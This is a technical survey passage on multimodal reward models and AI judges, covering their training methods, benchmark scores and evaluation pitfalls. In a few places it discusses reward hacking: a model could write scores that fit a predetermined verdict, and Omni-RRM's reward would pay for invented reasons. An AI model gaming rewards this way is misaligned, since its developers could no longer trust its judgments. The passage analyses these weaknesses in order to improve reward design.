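| Model in training | Test | Before | Other pairs | UnifiedReward's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B (answers about images) | LLaVA-Bench | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B (answers about videos) | MSRVTT | 52.8 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| SDXL-Turbo (images) | PickScore | 43.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| T2V-Turbo (videos) | VBench | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.1 |

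The largest gains in understanding came on open-ended questions. Multiple-choice scores barely changed (63.3 to 63.5 on Video-MME), and scores for reading text in images fell slightly (80.1 to 79.5 on TextVQA). A language model graded the MSRVTT answers, and other reward models rated the images, so these results don't show that people prefer the new outputs.

For SDXL-Turbo, about 14,000 automatically labelled pairs of the model's own images still did better than pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of some 851,000 human choices between images. PickScore was trained on the same collection, which should have favoured the human data.

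Only a small part of the gain in image generation came from training the reward model on other tasks as well. Training SDXL on preference pairs chosen by a reward model that had learned only from generated images raised its PickScore from 57.8 to 66.1. Using pairs chosen by UnifiedReward instead raised the score by a further 2.2 points.

### What written reasoning added

UnifiedReward gives at most a short reason for its verdicts. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (May 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues trained it to reason at length before giving its verdict. The resulting model, UnifiedReward-Think, scores both responses on several dimensions and adds up the scores. In one published example, it compares two pictures of a boy eating ramen on fit to the caption, aesthetics and authenticity. The first gets 9, 8 and 9 and the second gets 8,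 7 and 7, so the first wins by 26 to 22.

Training had three stages:

1. The model imitated 5,000 examples of reasoning by GPT-4o, all about generated images and all ending in the correct choice.
2. It then reasoned about a much larger set of pairs from all four tasks, and trained on its own reasoning wherever its verdict matched the label. This is rejection sampling.
3. The pairs it got wrong went into GRPO. The model wrote eight attempts per pair and earned one point for the right format and one for the right verdict.

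| Model | Answers about images | Generated images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| After stage 1 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| After stage 2 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 |
| After stage 3 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 |
| After stage 3, answering without reasoning | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO but no reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 |

Imitating GPT-4o's format made the model slightly worse, and the improvement came from practice on labelled pairs. Once trained, the model lost less than one point when it skipped the reasoning. A developer who needs millions of scores could therefore train with reasoning and skip it when scoring. The last row suggests that reasoning during training added one to five points, though the model in that row also skipped the first two stages and so had less training.

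The biggest gain within VL-RewardBench, on answers that describe things not in the picture, is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report a rise from UnifiedReward's 58.1% to 72.7%, but the original UnifiedReward paper gives that model 78.4% in the same category. The two papers' overall scores for UnifiedReward are much closer, at 67.5% and 66.1%.

Training on the hard cases also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, the model picks the better response 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model then disagrees with the label on 26% of pairs. The label is wrong in 31% of these hard cases, and there GRPO would reward the model for reaching the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues argue that a correct verdict indicates sound reasoning, because the verdict follows from the total score. But a model can produce scores that fit a predetermined verdict,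 and with only two options, even poor reasoning often leads to the right one.

### Criteria that change with the case

UnifiedReward-Think applies much the same few dimensions to every pair. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts the dimensions to the prompt and the outputs. "Personalized" here means adapted to each case, not to an individual user's taste. For images, the model always assesses fit to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics, but it selects the specific points under each and can add a dimension. For a video with a lot of physical contact, it added one for action and physics. The researchers first trained the model to imitate a stronger closed model's reasoning, then used DPO on pairs of its own evaluations. When only one evaluation in a pair had the right verdict, it was the preferred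 one. When both were right, a closed model chose the one whose criteria suited the case better, and people checked the choice. UnifiedReward-Flex covers only generated images and videos, whereas the original UnifiedReward also covers understanding. It also sets its own criteria, while *Omni-Reward* (2025) takes them from the user.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further with a model that writes a checklist for each case, answers every item yes or no, and then scores the image. Training on about 48,000 generated and edited images with checklists and expert-calibrated scores raised the model's accuracy on GenAI-Bench from 58.9% to 70.1%. This gain combines the effects of the checklists and the new data, so it does not show how much adaptive criteria contribute alone.

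To keep the Bradley-Terry formula from pushing scores ever further apart, Bai and colleagues also used a reward that stops growing once the gap between scores exceeds a set margin. Accuracy rose to 71.2%, and good and very good images still received different scores.

### Learning from text preferences

Preferences about text are far more plentiful than preferences about images or videos. In *MSRL*, a different team, Wang and colleagues, used them to teach a generative reward model to reason before it worked on pictures. They trained it in stages:

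1. The model imitated 40,000 text judgments with reasons, then practised on 400,000 text preferences with reinforcement learning. The parts that process images stayed frozen.
2. It practised on about 20,000 multimodal pairs in which captions by GPT-5 replaced every image or video. The team then trained it to produce the same captions and reasoning from the pictures themselves.
3. It practised on about 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos.

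The comparison model started from the same 8-billion-parameter base as MSRL and was trained on the same multimodal preferences, but without the text stage or reinforcement learning. Compared with that model, MSRL raised accuracy from 66.6% to 75.9% on answers about images, from 70.2% to 75.7% on generated images, and from 68.3% to 81.4% on generated videos.

The team then removed one stage at a time and tested the model on answers about images. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.8% without the text stage, but only to 72.6% without the final stage, so most of the skill came from text and captions. The text stage added about 13 points on general questions but only about 5 on spotting invented details, which requires close inspection of the picture. The team did not repeat this test on generated images, so the gain on those could come from the text preferences or from reinforcement learning of any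 kind.

A reward model that learns to judge through captions could learn to ignore inconsistencies between the images in a mixed response. For example, the captions for a recipe's pictures may all mention a pan but leave out that it gets deeper each time.

### A reward model without preference labels

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did without preference labels almost entirely. They took captions from the web and changed a detail in most of them, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They then trained a scalar reward model to score the original higher. The underlying model, Qwen3-VL, stayed frozen, and training adjusted only a short list of weights w:

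score = w · (average of the model's internal values over all tokens in the response)

The smallest version has 2,048 weights. Labelled data was used only to choose which layer of the network to read, and the best layer was always several below the top.

Small edits matter because the reward model learns every consistent difference between the preferred and rejected responses. When Li and colleagues paired human captions with a model's captions of the same images, the reward model learned to recognise human writing. It was right only 36% of the time on a benchmark where models wrote both answers in each pair.

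The largest version, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. On MMRB2, which also includes generated images, edited images and interleaved responses, it averaged 59.9% over the four tasks. The same Qwen3-VL model scored 64.6% when Li and colleagues prompted it to act as a judge. The reward model takes less compute to use, since it needs one pass per response, while the judge writes a verdict for each pair in both orders. The reward model was trained without any human preferences, so the 4.7-point gap doesn't show that scalar reward models are worse in general.

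Training reward models to judge captions did not always help them judge generated images. Li and colleagues had several reward models choose the best of twelve generated images, then used an object detector to check whether each chosen image contained what the prompt described. The smallest caption-trained model did 6.5 percentage points worse than random choice. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on 3,000 pairs of images from the same generator, labelled by the same detector, did 5.4 points better than random choice.

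Benchmark accuracy did not predict usefulness. Two reward models trained on different parts of the caption data scored nearly the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%), but 72.0% and 78.4% at recognising invented details. Another was trained on a model's own checked answers, and the captions it chose mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the model's default captions. Yet it scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for the version it replaced. Li and colleagues advise developers to test a reward model on outputs from the model they plan to improve.

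### Where these models break

Older reward models score lower on images from newer generators. Bai and colleagues measured UnifiedReward at 67.9% on GenAI-Bench, from 2024, but at 59.8% on the generated images in the more recent MMRB2. HPSv3, a reward model for images only, fell from 70.8% to 60.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 73.1% and 74.4%, so the newer benchmark is not simply harder. The specialised models probably learned from images with cruder faults than those current generators produce, although the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and annotators.

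HPSv3++, the June 2026 successor to *HPSv3*, was designed for this problem. It was trained on preferences for images from the strongest generators, using a method meant to preserve what the model already knew. It also accounts for how capable the generator is and how far its reinforcement learning has progressed.

Responses with several images pose a different problem, because UnifiedReward and MSRL were trained on comparisons with at most one generated image or video on each side. Video training gives them some practice with sequences, and UnifiedReward-Think describes video as a form of multi-image understanding. But neighbouring frames of a video should look almost the same, while the pictures in a recipe should show the same pan at different stages. A reward model that judged recipes by its standard for video could favour one with two nearly identical photographs.

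For interleaved responses, a developer could treat the text of each step as a caption and use UnifiedReward to score roughly how well the picture beside it matches. This would work poorly for steps such as "leave to rest for ten minutes", which do not describe a picture. Like any method that scores steps one at a time, it would also fail to detect drift, repetition and missing steps.

The scalar model from Li and colleagues can process a whole interleaved response, but its formula averages over tokens, so a picture with many tokens can outweigh the instruction beside it, as in DPO. The model processes tokens in order, so the tokens of a later picture can reflect a mismatch with earlier text. However, the model probably has not learned to detect such mismatches, because its training pairs contained one image and one caption at a time.

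## Reward models that add audio and stated criteria

UnifiedReward judges text, images and video but cannot process sound, and users cannot set its criteria. *Omni-Reward* addresses both limits. Zhuoran Jin, Hongbang Yuan and colleagues released it in October 2025, and it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

### Preferences under a stated criterion

*Omni-Reward* adds a criterion in plain words to each preference pair, and the label records which response is better by that criterion.

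In one example from its benchmark, the user wants the coffee in a picture replaced with beer. The criterion is that a cup of beer, with recognisable foam and colour, should stand where the coffee was. The annotators preferred response B. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, chose response A. It objected that B contained several glasses and had also changed the cupcake. Those objections have little to do with the stated criterion, but they would decide the matter under a different one:

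| Criterion | Better response |
|---|---|
| The coffee has clearly become beer, with foam and the right colour | B, according to the annotators |
| Everything except the coffee looks as it did before | A, if GPT-4o described the pictures correctly |

The second criterion is hypothetical, but it shows why a reward model's input needs to include the criterion. A scalar reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses cannot fit both labels. Its Bradley-Terry loss over the two labels is lowest when it gives A and B equal scores, and even then the loss is 0.69 on each label. The scalar model in Omni-Reward also takes the criterion as input, so the same picture can score high under one criterion and low under another.

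### Training data and benchmark

The training data contains about 248,000 general preference pairs from existing datasets and 69,000 new instruction-tuning pairs, which each include a criterion. For each new pair, GPT-4o took an existing pair and wrote a criterion that favoured one of the two responses. Three other models then checked that the label followed from the criterion.

| Response | General pairs | Pairs with a criterion |
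|---|---|---|
| Text | 50,000 | 24,277 |
| Text about an image | 133,124 | 28,178 |
| Generated image | 52,944 | 17,064 |
| Generated video | 11,795 | 0 |

None of the pairs contains audio, so any skill the reward models have with sound must come from the model they started from or carry over from other media.

The benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, has 3,725 pairs in nine tasks, covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. In four tasks, the responses are text, answering either a text-only prompt or a question about an image, a video or a recording. In the other five, the responses are generated images, videos, audio clips or 3D objects, or edited images. People wrote the criteria and labeled the pairs. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were too vague or too narrow, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. All three annotators were doctoral students who co-wrote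 the paper, so the labels reflect a narrow group, though a precise criterion leaves less room for personal taste.

The team reports accuracy both with and without the pairs that annotators called a tie. When ties are included, the reward model must identify them. A scalar model's prediction counts as a tie when its two scores differ by less than a cutoff, and the team chose the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself. This makes the scalar models look slightly better than they would on new data.

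Chan and colleagues presented a different benchmark, also called Omni-RewardBench, at the ACL conference in 2026, so a score reported under that name could come from either one.

### The two Omni-Reward models

The scalar model is based on MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small open model that accepts audio, and was trained on all the data. The reasoning model is a generative reward model trained with GRPO on only 10,000 pairs. It is based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which does not accept audio.

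| Accuracy (%) | Scalar | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ties excluded | 73.7 | 69.7 |
| Average, ties included | 65.4 | 60.2 |
| Seven tasks without audio, ties excluded | 74.5 | 69.7 |
| Answers about audio, ties excluded | 75.5 | – |
| Generated audio, ties excluded | 66.4 | – |

The scalar model's averages cover nine tasks and the reasoning model's only seven, but the scalar model also scores higher on the tasks they share. The two started from different models, and the scalar one had about thirty times as much data, so the gap doesn't show that scalar reward models are better in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024 that the team prompted but didn't train, averaged 76.7% on the seven tasks without audio.

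The audio results are encouraging because the model improved without training on any audio pairs. MiniCPM-o-2.6 started at 69.8% on answers about audio and gained about 6 points, and it started at 54.8% on generated audio and gained about 12. Training on text pairs alone brought most of the gain on answers about audio, and training on answers about images brought most of the gain on generated audio. But the tests are narrow, because one generator, Tango, produced all the audio clips, and the answers about audio came from only two models.

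Without the pairs with criteria, average accuracy fell from 73.7% to 65.9%. On text answers it fell from 85.8% to 62.3%, which is lower than the 74.0% that MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored before any training. General preferences had evidently taught the model a fixed idea of a good answer, which made it less accurate when the criterion was different. On generated images and generated audio, removing these pairs changed accuracy by less than one point, perhaps because the criteria for those tasks mostly favoured the response that looked or sounded better anyway.

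Prompted judges have the same difficulty. The team first asked each model for its preference without a criterion, then compared its accuracy on pairs where the criterion supported that preference with its accuracy on pairs where the criterion conflicted with it. Accuracy was 26% lower on the conflicting pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 19% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this drop would occur even if the models followed criteria well, because the conflicting group also contains pairs that are hard for the models to judge.

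For an illustrated recipe, a criterion could be that the same pan appears in every picture, or that no picture repeats another. Omni-Reward's training data includes no criteria like these and no illustrated responses. All its examples are single-turn, so the criterion would have to restate any requirement from earlier in a conversation.

### Omni-RRM: written comparisons without human labels

In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model that compares two answers against a fixed rubric covering fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The model writes a comparison for each criterion, gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 10 and names a winner. "Omni" refers to the questions, which can be about an image, a video or an audio recording, while the answers are always text.

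Models rather than people labelled the 41,000 training pairs. For each question, a stronger and a weaker model each wrote an answer. The stronger model's answer was often not the better one, so two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, judged every pair against the rubric. They preferred the weaker model's answer in 2% to 32% of cases, most often for audio. Kong and colleagues kept a pair only if both teachers chose the same winner, and they also removed malformed or uninformative examples. These steps discarded 10% to 29% of the pairs, depending on the source.

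Four annotators then checked 300 of the remaining pairs. Their majority choice matched the label for 83% of pairs, and at least three of the four accepted the written reasons for 79%. Two AI models had already agreed on all of these pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how the teachers handle pairs that are harder to judge.

Training had two stages. The model, which started from Qwen2.5-Omni, first imitated the teachers' comparisons. GRPO then rewarded its own attempts:

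reward = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.2 × format

The preference part depends on whether the winner and scores match the teachers' labels. The rubric part mostly depends on whether the model wrote something under each of the five points. A smaller share depends on whether comparative wording, such as "better" or "than", supports the verdict. No part checks whether a written reason is true. A model could claim that the better answer identified a sound that isn't in the audio and still earn the full reward.

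| Accuracy (%) | Base model | Trained without written reasons | Omni-RRM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (images) | 57.8 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (images) | 57.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| ShareGPT-Video | 66.3 | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Audio-HH-RLHF | 62.4 | 64.3 | 66.8 |

The average rose 10.8 points, from 61.0% to 71.8%. The paper's abstract lists 17.7% as the absolute gain, but it is the relative gain. Writing reasons helped on every benchmark, though least on audio.

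For the audio benchmark, Kong and colleagues converted the prompts in HH-RLHF, an established set of text preferences, to synthetic speech. The two answers stayed as text, and people's reasons for preferring one were based on that text. The same reward model scored 69.8% on the original text version, only three points higher than on the spoken version. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether the model can understand a spoken request and judge a written reply. It does not cover music, background noise or the sound of a voice, and Kong and colleagues say they found no suitable benchmark of real audio preferences.

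The smaller, 3-billion-parameter version scored 65.1% on this test after training on all three media, compared with 63.8% after training on audio alone. The combined training set was also more than three times as large, so the small gain may come from having more examples.

In best-of-N selection, Omni-RRM chose among five answers from Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. It beat a simple majority vote over the same answers by 0.6 points on questions about images, 0.9 on video and 1.7 on questions that combined sound and video. Each comparison took about four seconds on one graphics card, and a developer would have to weigh that time against the gains.

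### VA-Judger: video and sound together

A video with a soundtrack is a mixed response, so separate scores for picture and sound can miss a mismatch between them. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, trained a reward model that receives the prompt and two complete clips, with picture and sound, and compares them on five points:

- match with the prompt
- consistency between picture and sound, including lip movements
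- audio quality
- video quality
- completeness and coherence

The prompts are based on real clips from YouTube, Bilibili, films and television. One model described the clips, and another rewrote the descriptions as prompts. Huang and colleagues then made two kinds of pairs. The 4,390 easy pairs each compare a clip from Ovi, a weaker open generator, with a clip from a stronger one. The 9,146 hard pairs each compare two clips that the same generator made from the same prompt with different random seeds. The reward model can't judge a hard pair by general differences in quality between systems, so it has to find the particular fault, such as a slam heard before the door closes.

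In pilot studies of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels matched people's on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones. Huang and colleagues therefore used Gemini's labels for the easy pairs and had people label all the hard ones. The annotators chose a clip and marked which of the five points decided their choice. The dataset, VAPref-10K, has roughly 10,300 comparisons, made up of the hard pairs and 1,150 test pairs.

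VA-Judger starts from Qwen3-Omni and learned in three stages:

1. It imitated Gemini's written comparisons of the easy pairs.
2. It imitated Gemini's comparisons of hard pairs, but only those that chose the same clip as the annotator and scored it higher on every point the annotator had marked. Just under half passed this filter.
3. It practised on nearly all the hard pairs with GRPO.

In the last stage, half the reward is for choosing the right clip and half is for the share of the annotator's marked points on which the model scores the preferred clip higher. Suppose an annotator preferred clip 1 for its audio quality and its match with the prompt. If the model chooses clip 1 but scores it higher only on audio quality, the reward is ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. Unlike the rubric reward in Omni-RRM, this reward checks the model's scores against points a person marked, but it doesn't check the written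 explanations.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Clips from five unseen commercial models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven automatic metrics combined | 67.0 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, prompted to reason | 63.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| CLAP (sound and prompt only) | 51.3 | 52.0 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| VA-Judger | 76.3 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

The metrics in the first row measure one aspect each, such as picture quality or synchrony. VA-Judger clearly did better overall, but it was right on only two in three hard pairs, so its signal is still noisy. On the commercial clips, CLAP did at least as well, though it measures only how well the sound matches the prompt. The three-point gap between them could be chance, since there were only 500 pairs. Even so, people's choices between those clips seem to have depended heavily on sound, and judging sound and picture together brought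 no visible advantage.

Huang and colleagues also used VA-Judger to train LTX-2, an open generator of video with sound. For each prompt, LTX-2 made eight clips, and VA-Judger compared all 28 possible pairs. The researchers used the audio quality score to train the part of LTX-2 that generates sound, and the video quality score to train the part that generates pictures. They trained both parts on the average of the other three scores, which cover mismatches.

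Twenty people then chose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts. They chose the version trained with VA-Judger 62% of the time, a version trained on separate automatic metrics 28%, and the original LTX-2 10%. The two trained versions used the same reinforcement learning framework, so the result supports learning the reward from people's judgments of whole clips.

But DeSync, an automatic measure of the offset between sound and picture, worsened from 0.43 in the original LTX-2 to 0.59 with VA-Judger (lower is better). The version trained on separate metrics reached 0.23. Huang and colleagues point out that DeSync was part of that version's reward, which may explain its low value but not why VA-Judger's version did worse than the original model. Only one of VA-Judger's five scores covers synchrony, and that score shares its weight with two others, so training may have traded timing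 for better pictures and sound.

### Combinations that no reward model covers

| Reward model | Responses it judges | Where audio occurs | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Reward, scalar | Text, image, video, audio or 3D object, one medium at a time | In the request or the response | Stated in the input |
| Omni-Reward, reasoning | The same, without audio | Nowhere | Stated in the input |
| Omni-RRM | Text | In the request | Five fixed points |
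| VA-Judger | Video with sound | In the response | Five fixed points |

None of these reward models, or those in the previous sections, was trained to judge text, images and speech in one response, such as an illustrated recipe with spoken commentary. There is also no dedicated reward model for text with speech or for still images with speech, and none judges mixed responses by criteria the user states. MMRB2, from Hu and colleagues, tests judges on interleaved text and images but not on audio.

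*Modality Maturity Index* (2026) tests models that produce text, images, audio, video and documents. But its judge receives only one of these at a time, so it cannot detect when a spoken instruction contradicts a picture.

The synergy judge that Ji and colleagues trained for eval-anything comes closest, since it rates text with images, text with audio and images with audio. But checking two media at a time can miss a contradiction among three. Suppose the recipe's text says that the stock is in bowl A, the picture shows bowl A in blue and bowl B in red, and the voice tells the cook to pour in the stock from the red bowl. Each pair is consistent, because the text doesn't mention colour and the picture doesn't show which bowl holds the stock. Only someone with all three can tell that the voice names the wrong bowl.

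A reward model that received text, images and audio could still make too little use of one of them. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes an attempt to reward a model for accurately describing visual and audio input. The visual and audio scores had equal weight, but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often, so the reward favoured visual descriptions. For an illustrated, spoken recipe, a developer would need to check how often each score is awarded as well as its weight in the formula.

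## How well judges predict human choices between mixed responses

A developer who has no reward model for illustrated recipes can ask a general-purpose multimodal model to choose between two recipes. Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) measures how often such a judge picks the response that people picked. Meta released the benchmark in December 2025, and Hu and colleagues presented it at CVPR 2026.

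MMRB2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing images, producing an interleaved response, and reasoning about images. Only the interleaved task requires a mixed response, although some reasoning answers include sketches. The interleaved prompts come from four existing sources, with ISG-Bench supplying the most (421), and include requests for stories, how-to guides and predictions of how a scene will change.

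Six systems answered the interleaved prompts. Two were Google models that generate both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The other four were agents in which an OpenAI language model called an image generator. Hu and colleagues added the agents because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image often produced the wrong number of images. People preferred the agents only slightly, if at all. The best agent won 57% of its comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 53%, and the weakest agent 40%.

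### How the pairs were selected

Hu and colleagues chose the pairs for the three generation tasks in four steps:

1. Nine judges compared the two responses in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts per pair. The researchers dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (in practice, 17 of the 18) named the same response.
2. Three annotators rated the parts of each remaining response and then made an overall choice.
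3. Automated checks flagged disagreements, and reviewers at the annotation company examined them and corrected judgements where they thought it necessary.
4. The researchers dropped pairs with widely spread ratings, pairs with an average rating near the midpoint, and pairs that the majority called a tie.

Annotators received about 5,900 pairs, and roughly half remained after the last step. Annotators agreed 95.2% of the time on the remaining interleaved pairs, excluding ties.

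Steps 3 and 4 partly produce the 95% figure. Suppose three annotators are each right 75% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from the 62.7% agreement that Ji and colleagues measured on mixed responses. All three then make the same choice on 0.75³ + 0.25³, or about 44%, of pairs. A benchmark that kept only those pairs would show 100% agreement, although any two of the annotators agree on just 62.5% of all pairs. The selection is still useful, because about 96% of the labels it keeps would be right. But the 95% figure overstates how often people agree on ordinary illustrated recipes, so a judge that scores lower on ordinary pairs may be doing as well as a person.

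Selection also makes a judge's accuracy harder to interpret. Step 1 removes pairs that are easy for judges, which lowers every score, but step 4 removes pairs that people disagree on, which probably raises scores. A judge's accuracy on unselected pairs could therefore be higher or lower than its MMRB2 score.

### Accuracy on interleaved responses

Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. A judge that always chooses the first response therefore scores 50%. No ties remain among the human labels, so a tie verdict counts as wrong.

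| Judge | Interleaved responses (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.5 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 | 50.4 |

With 1,000 pairs, chance can move a score by two or three points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B scores nearly as high. GPT-4o, which many earlier benchmarks use to score responses, does only moderately better than guessing. Most of these judges do better on interleaved responses than on single images, perhaps because a longer response gives them more differences to find.

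Asking a judge several times helps very little. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts from the same judge and averaged the results over all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 71.3% to 72.5%, and the Qwen3-VL models didn't improve at all. If a judge with 71.3% accuracy made independent errors each time, the majority of nine verdicts would be right about 92% of the time. These judges evidently repeat the same mistakes, which collecting more votes can't correct.

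All the judges in the table date from 2024 or 2025. Newer results on the interleaved task are scarce, but *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reports one for a judge of the same name, trained from the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The judge describes the pictures, lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against its descriptions, and then gives scores. Its GRPO training rewarded it for choosing the labelled winner and for keeping its choice when the two responses were swapped.

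MJ1 predicted human choices between interleaved responses 73.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the untrained model. Its 70,000 training examples covered generated images, edited images and answers to questions about images, but no interleaved responses. Training on single images therefore seems to carry over partly to longer responses. MJ1 scores 5.8 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on generated images but 2.9 points lower on interleaved responses. This may be because its format has only one slot for describing all the pictures in a response, which works better for one image than for several.

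Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, tested several newer general-purpose models, but only on the tasks with single images:

| Judge | Generated images (%) | Edited images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 68.5 |

In Kan and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5 did in Hu and colleagues' tests (70.5% and 73.8%). The judges may have been given different instructions, but a developer can't assume that a newer model is a better judge. Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same scores on both tasks that Hu and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so those may not be new measurements.

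### Whether the filter favours Gemini 3 Pro

The nine judges used to remove easy pairs included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. This could put the first two at a disadvantage, because the filter removes pairs on which they agreed with the consensus, and the consensus is usually right.

Suppose a filtering judge and an outside judge, which had no part in forming the consensus, are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. The filter then removes 300 pairs. The filtering judge was right on 294 of those and the outside judge on 285. On the remaining 700 pairs, the filtering judge scores 72.3% and the outside judge 73.6%. This 1.3-point difference is as large as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on interleaved responses.

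The real effect is probably smaller. The filter removed a pair only if at least eight of the nine judges chose the same response in both orders, and the nine included weak models such as Gemma 3 4B. Gemini 3 Pro would rarely get such an obvious pair wrong, so it lost nearly as many easy correct answers as the other judges did.

Hu and colleagues built the reasoning task's pairs from annotators' checks of each answer, without using the nine judges. Gemini 3 Pro has its widest lead on this task, with 79.5% against 70.2% for GPT-5 and 66.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter therefore can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro comes first overall. Its narrow lead on interleaved responses could still be due to the filter or to chance.

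### Pairs from the same model

In about three-fifths of the interleaved pairs, both responses came from the same system. All five of the best judges were less accurate on these pairs:

| Judge | Same system (%) | Different systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0 | 76.3 |

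VA-Judger showed a similar gap on video with sound. Both gaps probably arise because two attempts by one system differ less in general quality, so the judge has to find a particular fault. The three leading judges are level on pairs from different systems, and Gemini 3 Pro's small overall lead comes from the same-system pairs.

Pairs of responses from the same model are the better guide for training, because best-of-N selection and GRPO compare several responses from one model. DPO does too when a developer builds the pairs from the model's own outputs. If Gemini 3 Pro labelled such pairs with 72.8% accuracy, about 27 in every 100 would train the model to prefer the worse response.

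Errors also add up when a judge has to choose among many responses. If it compares eight recipes in a knockout tournament, the best recipe has to win three comparisons. A judge that is right 72.8% of the time would select it in 0.728³, or about 39%, of tournaments. The figure would be 55% with 82% accuracy and 12.5% with random choices. This calculation treats every comparison as equally hard, but in a real set of eight, some recipes would be easy to reject, and people might disagree about which one is best.

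### Does a higher score mean a more useful judge?

Hu and colleagues ran tournaments of this kind to see whether MMRB2 scores predict how useful a judge is for best-of-N selection. For each task, a strong model and a weaker one produced eight responses per prompt, and seven judges each picked a winner. For interleaved responses, they measured the winners' quality with ISG-Bench. They excluded ISG-Bench pairs from the judges' MMRB2 scores for this test so that the same prompts would not count toward both measures.

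The correlation between a judge's MMRB2 score and the quality of the responses it chose was above 0.8 for every task and model. When GPT-5 was the judge, the image generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%, and GPT-4o's score on EMMA, a test of reasoning about images, rose from 32% to 45%. Neither example involves interleaved responses.

The correlations are imprecise because they were computed from only seven judges. For a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. All eight correlations were high, which makes a chance result less likely, but they come from the same small group of judges. The judges also ranged from weak to strong, so the result is better evidence for choosing GPT-5 over a small open model than for choosing between two judges whose scores differ by one point.

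ISG-Bench scores responses automatically, so the interleaved result shows that better judges pick responses with higher automatic scores, but it doesn't directly show that people prefer those responses. Wang and colleagues, who built the BAGEL-style model for interleaved output, criticise ISG-Bench because several of its measures depend heavily on the structure of a response. A judge could do well on it partly by picking the response with the requested number of pictures.

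### Judges trained on mixed responses

Hu and colleagues also tested reward models trained on human preferences, but did not test them on the interleaved task. On generated images, UnifiedReward scored 59.8%, compared with 50.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that the tested version was built on, so preference data helped. UnifiedReward still scored well below GPT-5. Hu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evaluator designed for interleaved responses.

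At least two existed by then. In November 2024, Zhou and colleagues had introduced IntJudge together with OpenING, a benchmark of 5,400 requests with reference answers that people collected or wrote. The requests cover 56 tasks, including travel guides, interior design and cooking. IntJudge starts from Qwen2-VL-7B and learned from two kinds of pairs:

- In 6,014 pairs, annotators compared answers from two systems and chose a winner.
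- In 25,982 pairs, one model answered the request alone and the other had the reference answer to work from. The second answer automatically counted as the winner.

The automatic labels are plausible but can be wrong, because a model can produce a poor response even from good material. They still raised IntJudge's agreement with people by 7.8 points on systems whose answers were not in its training data.

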